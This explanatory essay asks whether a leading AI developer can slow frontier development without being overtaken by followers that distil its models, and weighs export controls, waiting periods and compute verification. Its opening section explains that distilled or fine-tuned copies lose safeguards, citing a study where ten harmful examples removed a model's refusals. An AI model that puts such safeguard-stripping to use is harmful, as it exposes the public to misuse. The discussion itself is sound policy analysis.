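Copying a model's abilities doesn't automatically copy its safeguards, because a follower distils a model for its skills and has little reason to collect examples of refusals. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that models built by distilling Claude without permission were unlikely to keep its safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism makes sense. The follower could train its model to refuse harmful requests by including enough examples of refusals, so losing the safeguards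 is partly the follower's choice.

Other safeguards are outside the model. OpenAI and Anthropic watch for suspicious accounts and run separate classifiers that block dangerous requests. A follower that copies their models' answers gets none of these safeguards. If it publishes its weights, whoever downloads them decides whether to run any such checks.

Refusals trained into a model are also easy to remove. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, made it obey almost any harmful instruction. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened its safeguards somewhat. A follower that builds on another company's weights may therefore accidentally damage the model's safeguards, and would have to test and repair them afterwards.

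Followers can still save on safeguard research by reading published work on monitoring and classifiers, just as they read about training methods. But much of the spending on safeguards goes to running them, and copying doesn't reduce that. If monitoring takes a fifth as much compute as the work it covers, a follower short of chips has to give up that compute every time. Such a follower may have to spend a larger share of its budget on precautions than the pioneer does.

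A follower's weak safeguards also reduce the benefit of the pioneer's own. Suppose a safeguard on the pioneer's model prevents one serious attack a month, and an equally capable open-weight model without that safeguard appears after six months. Attackers can then use the open model instead, so the pioneer's safeguard prevents about six attacks. If the lag is three months, the safeguard prevents about three attacks but costs the same to develop. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the model can exploit.

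This argument applies to misuse, but much less to a pioneer's control of its own models. If a follower such as Moonshot or DeepSeek releases an unprotected model, OpenAI may have less reason to refuse a customer's dangerous request. But isolating and monitoring OpenAI's own agents still protects its systems, and other companies', from break-ins by those agents.

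## Whether a leader can slow down without being overtaken

A leader that slows down gives its followers time to catch up, but it may also slow them down, because some of their progress comes from copying it. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that today's lag doesn't show how long American companies can delay without being overtaken. They ask instead how the gap with China would change if those companies slowed down.

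In their account, Chinese progress comes partly from China's own chips, researchers and data, and partly from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, espionage, researchers who return from American companies, and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large effect and is relatively easy to limit.

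### A 12-month stop

Suppose a follower is six months behind and moves as fast as the leader, which then stops for 12 months. For the first six months the follower can still learn from models better than its own, so it keeps its speed and draws level. After that it has only its homegrown progress. If d is the share of its progress that came from the leader, it covers the remaining six months at 1 − d of its old speed. With a lag of L months and a longer stop of T months, it finishes ahead by

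(1 − d) × (T − L)

months of progress at its old speed. The table shows how far ahead it is after a 12-month stop.

| Follower's lag at the start | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 months | 4.5 months | 0.9 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 0.6 months |
| 8 months | 4 months | 2 months | 0.4 months |
| 12 months | level | level | level |

With a six-month lag and d at 0.9, the follower ends up only about two and a half weeks ahead. But it catches up in every case, so its dependence on the leader does far more to prevent overtaking than to preserve the leader's lead.

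The follower may slow down as the gap narrows, because it has less left to learn from the leader. If the derived part of its progress shrinks in proportion to the gap, a follower that starts six months behind catches up in 8.3 months when d is 0.5, and is 1.8 months ahead after a year. When d is 0.9, it is still about two weeks behind after a year. But stopping could also speed followers up, if investors, customers or researchers left the leader for them.

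A leader can also slow down without stopping. At half speed, it loses a six-month lead in a year. A follower that has drawn level can pass it only if the follower's homegrown speed is more than half its old speed, which means d is below 0.5. If d is higher, the two stay roughly level while the leader stays at half speed.

### Which kinds of help run out

The derived share that tilmanr and Schaeffer describe is broader than d in the formula, because some kinds of American help would continue after the follower had caught up.

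| Source of the follower's progress | Does it run out once the follower is level? | What could reduce it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Mostly | Blocking distillers, withholding models |
| Copied methods and returning staff | Mostly, after a delay | Secrecy and security |
| Practice tasks from American suppliers | Partly | Limits on sales |
| American models used as research assistants | No, but they stop improving | Limits on access |
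| Smuggled chips | No | Enforcing export controls |
| The follower's own chips, researchers and data | No | Controls on chipmaking equipment, slowly |

A follower could owe most of its progress to the United States and still have a low d if most of that help was smuggled chips.

The tenfold saving claimed in Beijing gives a rough idea of how large d might be. Suppose a follower keeps pace with the leader using a tenth of its research compute, and the whole saving comes from copying. Once the follower catches up, it has to do its own searching with a tenth of the compute the leader used. If progress is proportional to compute, the follower's speed falls to a tenth of what it was, so d is 0.9.

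However, research speed probably grows more slowly than compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If the same relationship held for a tenfold difference in compute, the follower would keep 31% of its speed, so d would be 0.69. A follower that began six months behind would be just under two months ahead after the leader had stopped for a year.

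If copying the leader cut compute by only a factor of 3, and the rest of the saving came from narrower aims or better engineering, d would be 0.67 on the first assumption and 0.43 on the second. The more compute a follower saves by copying, the more it slows down when there is nothing left to copy.

Nobody has measured d, and the lag isn't enough to work it out. A follower with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should be about eight and a half months behind, whether it developed those methods itself or got them from the leader. The newsletter post *America First* argues that pacing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too, based on researcher Gavin Leech's rough breakdown of what went into Kimi K3. The post's author isn't sure how confident Leech is in the numbers.

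### Stopping releases or stopping development

By contrast, if the leader stops releasing models but keeps developing them, its real lead grows. If d is 0.5, a follower that began six months behind will be three months past the leader's last public model after 12 months. The leader's internal models will be 12 months past that model, so its real lead will have grown from six months to nine. If d is 0.9, it will have grown to more than 11 months.

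Stopping releases protects the lead, but it doesn't slow the development of dangerous abilities inside the company. It also makes the leader look as if it has been overtaken, which could prompt politicians to demand faster development.

A leader could instead stop development and keep releasing models it has already built. If it has two months of unreleased progress, a follower six months behind the public models is eight months behind the leader's best model. The leader can stop for eight months before the follower catches up, although each release gives the follower something new to copy.

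### What people proposed in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague, possibly because the government had recently restricted several models.

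About six weeks later, some of the companies' leaders were more direct. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and claimed that a coordinated strategy would give developers this time without giving up the American lead.

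The formula suggests that a leader would find it difficult to slow down without being overtaken unless followers slow down too. To spread one year of progress over two years, American companies would have to move at half speed. A Chinese developer six months behind would catch up after one year, and if its d were 0.3, it would be 2.4 months ahead by the end of the second. With d at 0.5 or more, it would not get ahead, but the American companies would still lose their lead.

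*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned the idea into principles for legislation. One is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which companies would not be allowed to use a much stronger new model to improve future models. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei said the wait could grow over time and that Anthropic had also postponed its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

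### Sixty to ninety days against the measured lags

During a 90-day wait, the company can continue its research with its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed the new model would have provided. The wait would therefore take less than 90 days off its lead, which was 93 days over Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December by Raschka's measure.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that loss with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

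| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |
| 14 days' wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days (to dangerous abilities in general) | not given | not given |

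Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. The delays add up over successive models, so a 60-day wait can postpone superintelligence by more than 60 days.

If followers didn't slow down at all, a delay of about two months would use up most of a 93-day lead. By the time AI could do nearly all office work, the delay would be longer than that lead, but still shorter than the 8 to 10 months by which open models trailed on private tests. So whether Amodei's proposal would make America lose its lead depends partly on which tests we trust. The lag could also change in the meantime, since automated research may help the companies with the most compute.

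If Anthropic sells a new model while it is still waiting to use that model for AI research, a customer abroad could use it for that purpose first. Anthropic could avoid this by waiting during the weeks of testing before release, when no one else has the model.

An American company's closest follower is another American company. OpenAI and Anthropic were about a week apart in November, and both do their own research, so their d relative to each other is probably low. If Anthropic alone stopped development for a year, OpenAI could end up most of a year ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem and reports a growing consensus that a slowdown may be needed but that no lab can slow down alone without losing too much ground. Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would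 need government support.

### Would China use the time?

American politicians' main objection to slowing down is that China would carry on. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that there could be no moratorium on AI development without losing the competitive edge to China. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". His solution was to lengthen the lead first, and he said that with a lead of two years, America might spend six months on safety.

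That would leave an 18-month lead. With the lags measured in 2026, a six-month stop would use up most or all of the lead, and the follower would move ahead on some public tests.

Parrack replies that America's important advantage is its compute, which he puts at nine times China's, rather than its few months' lead in research. By his estimates, a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, so it could match the counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Even if the two countries' models became equally capable, America could run about nine times as many copies.

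If followers need only a tenth of the compute, the first part of this argument doesn't work while the Chinese company is still copying, because 1/3.5 of the American company's compute is nearly three times what it needs to keep up. Once it is level with the American company, it has to do its own research, and having less compute becomes a full disadvantage. His second point holds either way, because copying a model doesn't reduce the compute needed to run it for millions of users.

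On these numbers, a leader seems able to take precautions that use compute instead of time and still stay ahead. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put America's compute advantage at tenfold. If all American AI work needed 20% more compute for monitoring, roughly what OpenAI reported in August, the advantage would fall to about 8.3-fold.

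Parrack also argues that pacing might not slow America down overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. But OpenAI was still at the frontier after them, so they don't show that a steadier pace would have been faster overall.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how much a small lead matters. He accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which abilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. A follower that finishes two weeks ahead gains little if AI's effects depend on factories, energy and deployment, but it could gain a great deal if a brief lead in automated research can grow by itself.

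### Who gets to set the pace

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the companies should slow down if they want to, without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than government approval. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that he had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

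Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei's role, but wants more government control. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for the race to slow down.

The waiting period applies only to models much stronger than earlier ones, so it restricts the leaders and not the companies catching up, which would make it an odd form of regulatory capture. Restrictions on distillation fit that charge better, since they protect the leaders' sales as well as their lead. Sacks's suggestion that companies slow down voluntarily doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, although liability could reduce it if every company faced the same threat of being sued. Amodei's proposal would let a qualified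 agency lengthen the wait, which partly answers Karpf's objection.

Other critics think the plan does far too little. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a decisive level of ability, in which case the waits, at 14 days each, would total 12 weeks.

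In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) prefers choosing the speed of AI development to pausing it completely. He thinks a complete pause would probably end with development resuming in a worse position. He complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters don't want.

### Export controls

Export controls on chips are meant to lengthen the lead by limiting followers' compute. Anthropic argues that compute is what holds Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close through loopholes in the controls and distillation. The company benefits from restrictions on its competitors, but others without that interest agree that compute is the constraint. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while America kept far more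 and better chips. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models stayed at least four months behind throughout.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to about two or three while the U.S. was tightening its controls. Other measurements don't show a steady decline, and even if there was one, we wouldn't know how large the gap would have been without controls. If the tenfold claim is right, the gap could also shrink while the controls work, because a follower kept short of chips may still have enough to copy the leader.

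If a follower needs a tenth of the leader's compute to keep up, controls have to push its compute below that level to stop it. By Parrack's figure, an American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, so the Chinese company's compute would have to fall almost threefold relative to the American company's. MiniMax and Z.ai already spend less than a tenth as much as Anthropic, and they are further behind than Moonshot on most measures.

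Export controls on chips do more to stop a follower getting ahead than to stop it catching up. A developer that used a tenth of the leader's compute to catch up needs far more to find the next method by itself. The policy researcher Gregory Allen told Congress in 2025 that there was some merit in the argument that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI. But he rejected the conclusion that developers don't need large numbers of advanced chips, partly because the published cost of DeepSeek's V3 model left out hundreds of earlier experiments.

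An older projection by CNAS suggests that the effect grows with time. By 2027, developers limited to the older chips that the controls allow could pay about ten times as much for the same training, which would cancel a tenfold saving from following. But even if the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls only threefold a year, a slow rate, that would make up for a tenfold penalty in about two years. A developer that only wants to reach that level would therefore be delayed rather than stopped. CEPA, another think tank, expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years despite the controls.

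The controls may also weaken. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from 2 December, describes the United States as facing a choice between bargaining with China over chips and enforcing the controls firmly.

### Cutting off distillation and theft

Limits on distillation could change the outcome of a slowdown much more than the present lag suggests. In the first calculation, the follower kept its full speed until it had caught up. Suppose it loses all its derived progress on the day the leader stops. It then gains only (1 − d) × T months on the leader, and the leader can stop for

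L / (1 − d)

months before it draws level.

| Follower six months behind | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a 12-month stop, with copying allowed | 3 months ahead | 0.6 months ahead |
| Position after a 12-month stop, with copying cut off | level | 4.8 months behind |
| Longest stop before it draws level, with copying cut off | 12 months | 60 months |

Nobody could cut off copying completely, because followers already have the answers they have collected, the methods they have read about and any weights that others have published. Partial limits should still help. By the rough relation between compute and lag used earlier, a follower that needed a fifth of the leader's compute instead of a tenth would be about two and a half months further behind.

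How well blocking distillers works depends on why followers need so little compute. If they save compute mainly by training on American models' answers, blocking distillers means followers need more compute to catch up. If they save it mainly by reading papers and knowing that a goal is achievable, blocking distillers does little, and pioneers would have to keep their discoveries secret.

A single theft of a model's weights can end the whole lead. If a follower steals the leader's best model on the day a 12-month stop begins, L falls to zero and, with d at 0.5, the follower finishes the stop six months ahead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" for this reason. He thinks the companies aren't on track to protect themselves against a foreign government, and that pacing would give them time to improve their security. CNAS adds that protecting the weights doesn't prevent distillation,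 which requires only the model's answers.

### An agreement that includes followers

Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible American lead. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, which would also show China that they are serious, and then to negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but supports coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

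China would have to see some benefit in an agreement. The law professor Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it won't accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks America should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal. The Chinese experts Qi quotes see both American calls to slow down and American calls to keep going as ways to contain China, and an agreement that froze the present ranking would confirm their view.

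If following takes a tenth of the compute, China has less to lose from an agreement and less to gain from breaking one. It can catch up with whatever level the agreement allows without a huge investment. If it carried on in secret after American companies had stopped, it would lose most of the help that had let it progress with so little compute. With d at 0.9, a year of cheating after drawing level would bring it 1.2 months of progress. With d at 0.5, it would bring six months, making cheating much more tempting.

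The US and Chinese governments have made a small start. Amodei welcomed a White House move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The think tank IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing talks on AI to draw up joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities, and to prepare ways to verify that both sides follow them.

### Enforcing compute limits as training gets cheaper

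Verification is harder when catching up takes less compute, because a hidden project that copies the pioneer needs fewer chips than inspectors might expect. Suppose an agreement bans training models more capable than the one that took the pioneer 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory. At 40% of that speed, a 10^26 FLOP run lasting 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. The table shows how many chips a secret project would need to reach the same capability if a follower's final training run takes a tenth of the compute and the requirement keeps falling.

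| Time since the pioneer's run | Requirement falls 3 times a year | Requirement falls 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2,900 chips | 2,900 chips |
| After 1 year | 960 chips | 180 chips |
| After 2 years | 320 chips | 11 chips |

Inspectors who could find only clusters of 29,000 chips would miss such a project from the start. The parties would also have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring a growing number of ordinary chip users under inspection.

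The last column is probably too pessimistic, because combining the 16-fold rate with a follower's need for only a tenth of the leader's compute counts some of the savings from distillation twice. Both rates also come from years when companies were racing to improve their methods, so compute requirements should fall more slowly if research slows down.

This is a reason to limit research compute as well as the size of training runs. Lifland prefers capping the compute used for AI research to Amodei's idea of blocking models whose abilities pass certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. A cap restricts the experiments that reduce how much compute later training needs, so limits on training runs lose their effect more slowly. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from other uses of the same chips, such as serving customers.

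A secret project to go beyond the frontier would also have to run its own experiments. Roughly 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 didn't go into final training runs, and much of that was used for experiments. Inspectors would be more likely to find a project that needed this extra compute than one that only repeated a known training run. An agreement could therefore prevent large secret advances for years after it could no longer stop others from reaching the level where the leaders had paused.
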